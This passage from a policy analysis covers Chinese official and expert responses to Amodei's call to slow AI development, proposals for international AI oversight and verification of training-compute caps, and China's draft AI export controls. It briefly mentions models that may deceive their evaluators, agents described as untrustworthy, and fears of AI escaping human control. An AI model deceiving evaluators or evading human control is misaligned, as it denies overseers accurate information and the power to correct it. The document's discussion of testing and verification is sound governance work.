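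The Foreign Ministry was more restrained. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He didn't say whether China would slow down if others did. His answer is an official position, unlike a *Global Times* editorial, which shows only what the authorities are willing to see published. Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry also condemned the essay as proof of American technological hegemony, but ABC News links similar remarks by the ministry to a separate American accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

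On the day Guo spoke, TC260 released its third framework, with its warning about "self-accelerating" AI. TC260 and Amodei were worried about much the same thing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, in remarks relayed by The News International. But Amodei wants developers to slow down, whereas TC260 wants attention and vigilance while development remains the first priority.

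### Scientists and companies

The Chinese experts who replied to Amodei mostly questioned his motives. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheap, capable Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute and used to work with Amodei, says that AI companies become more important in policy and gain higher valuations when people see their technology as decisive for civilisation. He adds that people should take long-term risks seriously.

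Xiao takes AI risk seriously and wrote in 2025 about addressing "existential risks" together with the United States. Nine days before Amodei's essay came out, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposed that the two countries work towards common expectations for testing models before release and that a joint technical group meet regularly, but not that they pause or slow development. Xiao also asked both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Amodei's essay, which included a list of restrictions, came out less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump.

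A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, gave a more personal view in a blog post that went viral in China. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, and he expects AI to match him within a year. He keeps working because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

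An enforceable agreement to slow down is meant to solve this problem, since nobody gains by stopping alone. But Liu didn't ask for one. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and concluded that the best protection is to make powerful AI cheap and open to everyone. The comparison is grotesque, but the online comments were overwhelmingly supportive. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down.

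Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up their pace" in order to feel them. He acknowledged a need for balance, but his argument is odd because it would have developers take on more risk in order to learn about it. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, considers acceleration the wrong answer for both China and the United States. There was also more evidence of risk within China than Xu suggested, including the Kimi K3 incident that summer and a paper in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warned that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

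The bluntest rejection of a slowdown came from Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He argued that development should not be restricted over one concern or another, and wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy. His 2021 paper warned of catastrophe without enough countermeasures. The two positions are compatible if the countermeasures are ready in time.

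None of the five regular IDAIS signatories seems to have publicly endorsed Amodei's plan. That is understandable even for those who want AI to slow down, since endorsing it would have meant siding with an American executive who wanted to restrict their country's access to chips.

### Would a slowdown freeze an American lead?

No Chinese official appears to have set out the full case against slowing down, but the editorial and the experts' comments add up to an argument with four premises:

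1. American companies have the most capable models.
2. If everyone slows down, the leader stays in front.
3. The Americans intend to slow China more than themselves.
4. The companies that want a slowdown would profit from it, and won't really slow down.

On this view, a slowdown is a way to keep China behind.

The claim that America leads is broadly true, and Trump made it himself when he dismissed the calls to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). But the lead may be small. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Qi uses the figure to show that Americans are anxious, but it also weakens the Chinese case, because a freeze at that gap would preserve only a small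 American lead.

Whether slowing down preserves the American lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some measure of ability, the best Chinese model scores 90, and both improve by 20 points a year. China is then six months behind. If both countries halve their speed, the gap is still 10 points, but China would need a year to reach the current American score, so Beijing would have good reason to object.

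Suppose they agree instead that nobody may train a model that scores above 110. The American developer reaches the limit in six months and has to stop. The Chinese developer catches up six months later. A ceiling therefore helps whoever is behind, unlike a speed limit, which protects the leader.

The appeals with Chinese signatories would cap how capable AI systems can become. In March 2023 no Chinese company had a model as capable as GPT-4, so the pause letter would have stopped OpenAI and perhaps a few rivals while Chinese developers caught up. The superintelligence prohibition would also let whoever is behind catch up, as long as they stayed below the limit. Amodei's proposal is closer to a speed limit, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself among the principles for legislation in Amodei's November follow-up.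 Chinese critics have mostly treated all slowdowns as the same, so they have rejected the caps, which would suit China, along with the speed limit, which would not.

Amodei has written that he wants to slow China more than America. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, pointed out the contradiction between asking China to cooperate and trying to widen the lead over it. Amodei argues that the hardest problem with slowing down is what happens if China doesn't, and that a bigger lead would give America time to be careful. That is a coherent reason for an American to support export controls, but not for a Chinese official to accept them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

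One of Amodei's proposed restrictions, keeping models' weights from thieves and hackers, would make sense even without any rivalry. The Oxford signatories, who included Chinese scientists, had also asked for audits of developers' protection against model theft. If Beijing rejects his whole list as containment, it also rejects a safety measure that those scientists support.

The charge of hypocrisy also has some support. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, predicted that no company would really slow down because each wants the others to do it. American critics agree about the motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race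 it wants to slow. But he doesn't conclude that the race should go on. He thinks a contest among unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and doubts that the industry should police itself. If companies can't be trusted to slow down voluntarily, that is a reason for governments to set the rule and check compliance.

*Global Times* added that shutting China out of AI innovation and governance would raise the risk of losing control of AI. This is plausible, since a Chinese developer outside an agreement would have no duty to follow its precautions. It is also the best argument in the dispute for a joint slowdown, because it implies that any limit on AI has to include China.

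The four premises therefore justify rejecting Amodei's version, but they don't justify rejecting an equal ceiling for both countries. Neither government has proposed one. Trump refused to slow down at all, so Chinese officials have not had to say what they would do if Washington offered to stop at the same level as China. Beijing has opposed a slowdown on American terms, and its commitment to rapid development also conflicts with a general pause. No official Chinese text seems to mention the proposed prohibition on superintelligence.

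## International oversight bodies and verification

A limit on AI that binds both China and the United States needs someone to write it and someone to check that both comply. Chinese scientists and officials both want an international body for AI, but they differ on what powers it should have.

International bodies perform four main functions, though few perform all of them. In scientific assessment, experts review the evidence and report to governments on what it shows, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In discussion, governments exchange views and may agree on a declaration. In standard-setting, members write common rules or technical specifications, which may be voluntary. In inspection with penalties, outsiders check whether a country is keeping its promises, and the country faces penalties if it isn't. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects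 nuclear sites but mostly leaves penalties to its member states and the UN Security Council.

Governments readily join international bodies that publish reports or hold meetings, because they give up little by doing so. They give up much more by accepting inspections, which let foreigners into their countries' laboratories and data centres.

### The Venice proposals

The scientists' most detailed plan for an international body comes from the Venice meeting of September 2024. In the text that Noema published, the signatories describe a body that would start with discussion and gain stronger powers over time. At first it would bring together national AI safety authorities, which would help each other develop regulations and eventually audit them. It would also ensure that states adopted a minimum of emergency preparations, such as model registration. Later it could set standards for how parties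 verify that others are keeping an agreement. The signatories wrote that states would have to go further in the long run.

Each country's own authority would handle most of the daily oversight, under rules that the signatories called a Safety Assurance Framework. Experts and governments would first set early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

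The signatories wanted safety cases because tests give only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". They also wanted automatic checks after release, which would shut a model down if someone used it in conditions its safety case didn't cover. For example, a model approved for answering customers' questions might shut down if an engineer connected it to the controls of a chemical plant. They suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do.

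Countries could write different frameworks, provided they recognised each other's. If a Chinese authority approved a model, a Brazilian one could accept the approval without repeating the review. But Brazil would need reason to believe the Chinese authority had been strict, which is why the signatories emphasise verification so strongly.

The signatories expected governments to learn first how to verify a developer's test results and check that the promised safeguards were in place. Later, governments might also verify each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories listed independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips as verification methods. They wanted independent global funds to pay for research into these methods, and international teams to try to defeat the methods before anyone relied on them.

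They suggested a commercial penalty, in which states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. The Beijing signatories had put forward the same idea that March. It has a practical advantage over Security Council penalties, because China and the United States can each veto any Council measure against themselves, while a group of countries could close its markets without the approval of either.

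Losing market access would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, however. Leading American companies don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Beijing couldn't threaten them much by closing its market, while Chinese developers have users all over the world. The penalty would also be hard to enforce, because many of those users download open-weight models for free, and downloads don't pass through customs. Chinese officials would probably see the arrangement as another trade barrier unless they had helped write the standards.

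### The World Internet Conference report

A year later, similar ideas appeared at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises in Wuzhen. China Daily (2025) reports that the conference's AI committee released a study of global AI governance there on 8 November 2025. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. Its contributors included Hu Naying of CAICT, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that July, and Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one of the scholars' draft AI laws. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax also contributed, as did academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia.

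The contributors suggested that AI governance could learn from fields where governments already cooperate, citing the IPCC's scientific assessments, the World Trade Organization's binding arbitration, and the World Health Organization's legal rules on reporting epidemics. They also praised the IAEA for combining "rigorous inspections" with technical assistance, and thought its example could help governments establish credible ways to check compliance. The report comes from a conference that the CAC organises, yet Chinese official proposals for AI don't mention inspections.

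According to Concordia AI, the report proposes that countries agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten human survival and jointly restrict AI in sensitive areas of weapons research. They would share evaluation tools and testing platforms so they could warn each other early. If they identified a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols could include suspending dangerous experiments and halting a model's deployment. These protocols are much harder to agree on than the shared tools because somebody would need the authority to order the halt.

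The report also cites IDAIS as an example of scientists building a consensus on extreme risks. That is closer to direct evidence of influence than anything in TC260's frameworks, but Zeng was citing meetings he had attended, and an expert committee wrote the report, which doesn't commit any ministry to anything. Concordia AI thinks the report could shape the CAC's views. It also observes that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, so the framework remains unofficial.

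### The Global AI Governance Initiative and the Action Plan

China's official position on an international body begins with the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit on Chinese-backed infrastructure and trade. Many of the leaders attending came from developing countries, and much of the initiative's text addresses their concerns.

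The Initiative supports discussions within the UN about setting up "an international institution to govern AI". This comes near the end of its eleven proposals, after a call for a greater voice for developing countries and for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all. Earlier proposals call on countries to put people first and to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad. Others cover risk testing, privacy, discrimination and ethics.

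That clause is broad enough to include an inspectorate, but it commits China only to discussions and gives the institution no particular function. The clause also predates the first IDAIS statement, so the wish for an international body counts as parallel.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical. Most of its thirteen points concern development, including infrastructure, data and the use of AI in industry. On safety, it encourages governments to test and grade risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. For standards, it relies on existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. It also supports the two AI bodies that UN members were then negotiating. It does not provide for inspections.

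### China at the United Nations

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance were established in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence, which governments can discuss at the dialogue. In September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu confirmed China's support for both, according to AI Safety in China.

By contrast, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the Security Council that September that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Chinese diplomats could therefore present China as more cooperative than the United States without accepting any obligations, since neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a government to do anything.

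China has kept to this position since. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying on 15 September that no single country or company can solve the problem alone, and that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that Guo stressed the UN's role again later that month, when a reporter asked whether the new AI dialogue with Washington meant China was moving towards the American model.

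The UN suits Beijing partly because developing countries, many of which share China's wish for access to AI, are a majority in the General Assembly. China also has a veto in the Security Council. Chinese officials regularly ask for a framework based on "broad consensus", and a body that works by consensus lets any large country block a rule it dislikes.

At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). At the Security Council the next day, he spoke of common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He also demanded that AI companies answer for what they build, as aircraft and drug makers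 do (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Beijing doesn't seem to have replied to the call directly. The closest it came was a speech in the same Security Council debate by Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Fu supported the UN as the main channel and asked for a governance framework and standards with broad consensus. He said countries should make safety and controllability a baseline requirement and keep AI under human control. He also objected to states that stretch the idea of national security, build technological barriers or use a technological lead to interfere in other countries' affairs.

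Fu agreed that there should be a framework, but the published summary of his speech mentions neither a deadline nor independent oversight. He may simply have been reading a text that his ministry approved before Guterres spoke in Barbados. Xinhua's Chinese report on the Barbados summit does mention independent oversight, so editors in Beijing evidently did not find the idea too sensitive to print. The Chinese report leaves out the one-year deadline, which the agency's English report includes.

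### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Chinese officials present it as a supplement to the UN bodies, and Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

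SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* counts 37 members in WAICO after eight more countries joined. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States, Britain, India, Japan and the members of the European Union do not belong, so China is the only member whose developers compete at the frontier of AI.

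Under WAICO's founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, but it will also support the UN's work and match countries that need AI with suppliers. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO's aim as promoting cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

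Safety is thus one of WAICO's aims, but WAICO doesn't appear to have any power to enforce it. Neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions a right to inspect developers, a duty to report incidents or a penalty for members that ignore the rules. As described, WAICO couldn't stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, or even ask to see its test results. The Council could use its working groups to write safety standards, and Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025 that WAICO would promote cooperation on governance rules and technical standards. Many members have little AI industry of their own, so they might well adopt Chinese standards along with Chinese products. SESEC raises this possibility but doesn't reach a conclusion.

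In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 World AI Conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led groups and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology haven't been particularly successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants a broader range of countries to sign before she believes it is working.

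The table shows which functions each body or proposal covers.

| Body or proposal | Scientific assessment | Discussion | Standard-setting | Inspection with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement (2024) | Global research funds | From the start | Later | Later, with market access as a possible penalty |
| World Internet Conference report (2025) | Shared evaluations | Through the UN | Shared testing tools and joint restrictions | Points to the IAEA as a source of lessons |
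| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Not specified | Yes, on a new UN institution | General principles | Not mentioned |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Supports the UN panel | Supports the UN dialogue | Through existing organisations | Not mentioned |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Yes | No | No |
| WAICO (2026) | Joint research | Yes | Possible | No known powers |
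| Guterres's call (2026) | Through the UN panel | Through the UN dialogue | Common baselines | Independent oversight, penalties not specified |

### Why verification is the widest gap

No official Chinese proposal for AI includes inspections backed by penalties, which the Venice signatories made the eventual purpose of their international body. However, no Chinese official seems to have rejected the idea outright.

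If China and the United States agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model, the American government might want to check a Chinese company's claim that a training run was just below the cap. Researchers have suggested ways to check this without the company handing over the model. The company would save a copy of the model at regular points during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the copy, but it would no longer match if the company changed the copy later. The inspectors would then pick random stretches of the training, and a sealed computer would repeat them and compare the results with the fingerprints.

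If the company has lied about 5 percent of the stretches and the inspectors repeat 60 chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one lie. They would receive only a yes or no, not the company's data or code. But both governments would have to trust the sealed computer. The check would also miss any training run the company had not declared, so the inspectors would need to know about every large data centre in China.

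Inspections would expose sensitive information. A Chinese company that let inspectors into its data centre would show them how many chips it had and who made them. If some were American chips that had reached China despite export controls, Washington could use the inspection to find the smugglers and close the route. Beijing would then be helping to enforce restrictions it objects to. American companies would also worry about inspections, because they already accuse Chinese developers of copying their models. Either side might suspect that the other's inspectors worked for an intelligence agency.

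Chips that report how they are being used could reduce the need for on-site inspections, but the CAC has already objected to a similar idea. In July 2025 it summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The CAC sees a foreign chip that reports on its user as a security threat, even though a treaty might one day use such reports for verification. The US government would also be reluctant to rely on reports from Huawei's chips.

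Sovereignty is a more general objection. The 2023 Initiative and WAICO's agreement both stress respect for it, and the CAC's 2026 proposal on governing AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's forum. A foreign auditor who examined how Chinese regulators test AI would soon encounter tests for political content, which are a large part of the system, and Beijing would not want foreigners to evaluate its censorship. An agreement could cover only dangerous capabilities, but Chinese regulators would then need separate procedures for those. China accepts international inspectors at some nuclear and chemical sites, so sovereignty doesn't rule out inspection in principle.

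Chinese officials also insist on equal treatment. A rule based on capability would in practice apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, but it could still be unfair because whoever writes the tests can favour their own country's companies, perhaps by setting a threshold just above what those companies can already do. Concordia AI reports a related complaint from Zeng and colleagues that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border evaluations of frontier models.

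It is also unclear who would do the inspecting. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that need inspecting, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. A neutral inspectorate would have to hire some of them or train its own staff, as the IAEA did for nuclear technology over several decades. If the inspectorate reported violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and China, the two most important countries, could veto any punishment. A UN-centred system could still embarrass them, which would have some value, but the scientists wanted stronger enforcement.

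China also lacks the domestic requirements for frontier developers that an international body would verify. The Venice plan depends on national authorities that register models by capability and judge safety cases, and Chinese regulators do neither. China would need much of the oversight system that its own scientists asked for in Oxford before it could accept international checks of this kind.

### Chinese conditions and American doubts

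Chinese experts who favour cooperation have set conditions for it. Cai Cuihong demands reciprocity, and Xiao Qian asks for no new sanctions just before talks. Washington could meet both conditions without an international inspectorate. Zeng and colleagues also want many more countries to take part, and criticise export controls for leaving less room for cooperation. Wider participation would be harder to agree on, because the American government refuses to give UN bodies any control.

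Other Chinese scholars see the lack of verification as a weakness in existing agreements. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Xi of Jilin University complains that international AI rules are mostly non-binding principles, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to check compliance. She recommends stronger cooperation through the UN.

Many Americans doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement, and past cases support their doubt. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own businesses. Three years later a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. Chinese companies' unfulfilled Seoul commitments are another example.

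The Venice signatories reply that rivals need verification precisely because they don't trust each other. They point out that globally trusted verification methods have allowed states to make agreements despite wider tensions. The 2015 hacking agreement had no inspectors, so each government had to rely on its own spies to find violations and could deny whatever the other side found. Chinese officials can also name promises that Washington abandoned, such as the nuclear agreement with Iran, so an agreement that depends on both governments being honest would suit neither.

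The reply works for promises that outsiders can check in time, but it doesn't help much with the rest. If a secret training run produced a decisive advantage within a few months, an inspection a year later would come too late. For now, the most ambitious limits depend on methods that nobody has tested between hostile governments, so sceptics can reasonably wait until those methods have been tested.

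Even without an international agreement, outsiders can test whether an open-weight model helps with cyberattacks or tries to deceive its evaluators. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so American researchers can examine them without the Chinese government's permission, though they can't see how the companies trained them or what the companies haven't released. Chinese researchers can query the leading American models only through the developers' own services, if those are available to them. To show that it accepts equal treatment, the US government could ask American companies to let Chinese experts run the same tests on their models under supervision.

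## Development, capacity-building and opposition to containment

Chinese officials want equal treatment in far more than model testing. They write that every country has a right to develop AI, that richer countries should help poorer ones do it, and that no government should use security as an excuse to keep others out. The scientists' joint statements are mostly about preventing catastrophes and contain very little of this.

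Chinese officials complain about an "intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) between countries that have chips, data and engineers and countries that don't, and about what Beijing calls containment. To close the gap, they propose capacity-building, which means help with training, equipment and access. Containment refers to export controls, under which a government forbids companies to sell certain technology abroad without a licence, and to international groupings that leave China out. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese texts often make both complaints together, although the chip restrictions on China aren't the reason that Malawi, for example, has few data centres.

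### Development as a right, 2023 and 2024

The UN General Assembly declared development a human right in 1986, with the United States casting the only vote against. China has promoted the idea for decades, often in reply to criticism of its record on political rights.

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 applied the idea to AI. Under it, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, and barriers built through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which Chinese diplomats usually mean American sanctions and export controls. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes another clause, which calls for help to developing countries "to bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity". This agenda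 comes closest to the scientists' concerns on governance capacity, because a government needs trained staff to register models and judge a developer's safety evidence.

China then took the theme to the General Assembly, which adopted a Chinese draft resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building on 1 July 2024, by consensus and with more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution covers only non-military AI. In it, the Assembly asks countries to help developing ones with AI and to provide a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment.

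The United States co-sponsored the resolution, as China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that March. Co-sponsorship required little of either country because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding. The United States could support a "non-discriminatory business environment" without lifting any chip controls, though Chinese diplomats could later quote the phrase against those controls.

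Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's AI capacity-building plan at the UN in September 2024. Its five goals cover infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, skills, data, and AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. China's most concrete promise was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. Also in September 2024, the scientists in Venice asked every state to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. A government could pursue both aims by training foreign officials to test models, but the two texts don't refer to each other.

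### Xi's pledges in Shanghai

The pledges in Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 were larger. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also said China would set up centres for applying AI with six groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean. He said China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

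The training places come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, if they are shared evenly. That could make a difference to a small country's AI regulator, though hardly to its economy. Xi did not give a budget or reserve any places for safety. MAZU may well save lives by protecting people from storms, but it does not address risks from AI.

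His audience had reasons to welcome the offer. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said no country should remain merely a consumer of AI. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for meaningful access to AI technology, data infrastructure and localised tools. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated, and that developing countries receive very little AI investment.

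Accepting Chinese AI could also create a new dependence. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a rare opportunity for Beijing to make other countries rely on Chinese technology. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang quote, considers this an advantage. He argues that countries that receive good Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则). In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data so that it depends less on Chinese ones.

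Xi objected to containment in the part of his speech on risk. Immediately after asking for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control, he called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, call this a longstanding Chinese complaint. They quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who sees WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that includes Japan, Britain and India but not China.

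### Export controls as a safety risk

The complaint also appears in China's technical guidance. In the third AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 lists supply-chain risk among the "inherent" safety risks of AI. It says that certain countries use technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, such as export controls, to create barriers to development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It warns that this could stop supplies of chips, software, tools and services.

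Most of that sentence comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, including the phrase for maliciously cutting the global AI supply chain (恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链). The framework has listed this diplomatic protest among engineering risks since its first version in 2024, a few pages after hallucination and biased training data. The wording is distinctive enough to show where TC260 got the idea, but no one can show where it got its passages on AI escaping human control.

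The risk of losing access to American technology is real for a Chinese company, and planning for it is sensible. If a hospital in Chengdu runs its scans through software from an American supplier and the US government orders the supplier to stop, the hospital loses a tool its doctors rely on. But TC260 attributes inherent risks to technical defects and weaknesses, and a US government decision is neither. Classing such a cutoff as an inherent risk makes sense only if *anquan* means security as well as safety, so that it covers both protecting people from AI and protecting China's access to AI.

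This broad meaning affects what counts as a precaution. Replacing American chips with Huawei's reduces a safety risk on TC260's list, even if the model that runs on them is no easier to control. Foreign restrictions on chip sales create a risk on the same list, even when they are meant to slow the development of dangerous models.

### China's own draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, a month after the framework came out, China proposed its own export controls on AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Twelve concern solar power and five biomedicine.

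According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category under any circumstances, while those in the restricted category go through an official review. A 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident of its lead in the field.

The new draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find security flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports two more proposed prohibitions, one on the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and the other on agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Caixin's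 *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

A Commerce Ministry spokesman defended the draft in terms the London signatories could have used. In answers published by 凤凰网, he said that malicious-code technology could endanger national security and humanity's common security if "non-state actors" obtained it, and that controls would guard against misuse and keep AI under human control. He also repeated Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks. He said the draft followed international practice and wasn't aimed at any particular country, and he did not describe it as a restriction on other countries' development.

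The exceptions are generous. Anyone abroad could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program use another), but installing the model on servers abroad would require a licence. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get licences automatically, almost as soon as the developer applied. Xinhua reports that WAICO members would get extra help with exports for capacity-building, shared technology and joint rule-making.

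Beijing can argue that its export controls are reasonable. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that most items have exact technical limits. A ban on exporting automated malware is much easier to justify than a ban on selling the chips a country needs for all its AI. Xi objected to overstretching national security, which a government can do while keeping some secrets.

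But parts of the draft look like the practices that Xi criticised. Easier terms for WAICO members reward countries for joining a Chinese-led organisation. The solar controls are even harder to reconcile with a right to development, because poor countries would like to make their own panels and China dominates the industry. The ministry justifies the controls by citing the use of solar technology in space, defence and unmanned equipment. Beijing doesn't accept the same kind of argument when American officials make it about chips.

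The ministries' motives seem mixed. Cheung and Wang cite a July 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials there raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in the DigiChina forum that month, couldn't tell whether the emerging discussion of controls came from concern about misaligned models or about losing know-how. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the draft within China's competition with Washington.

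The public could comment until 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology would be the nearest thing China has to a red line on AI-enabled hacking, but it would cover only exports. A Chinese developer could still build an AI hacking system at home, which the Beijing signatories would have forbidden if the system could carry out seriously harmful attacks on its own.

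### Does exclusion make AI less safe?

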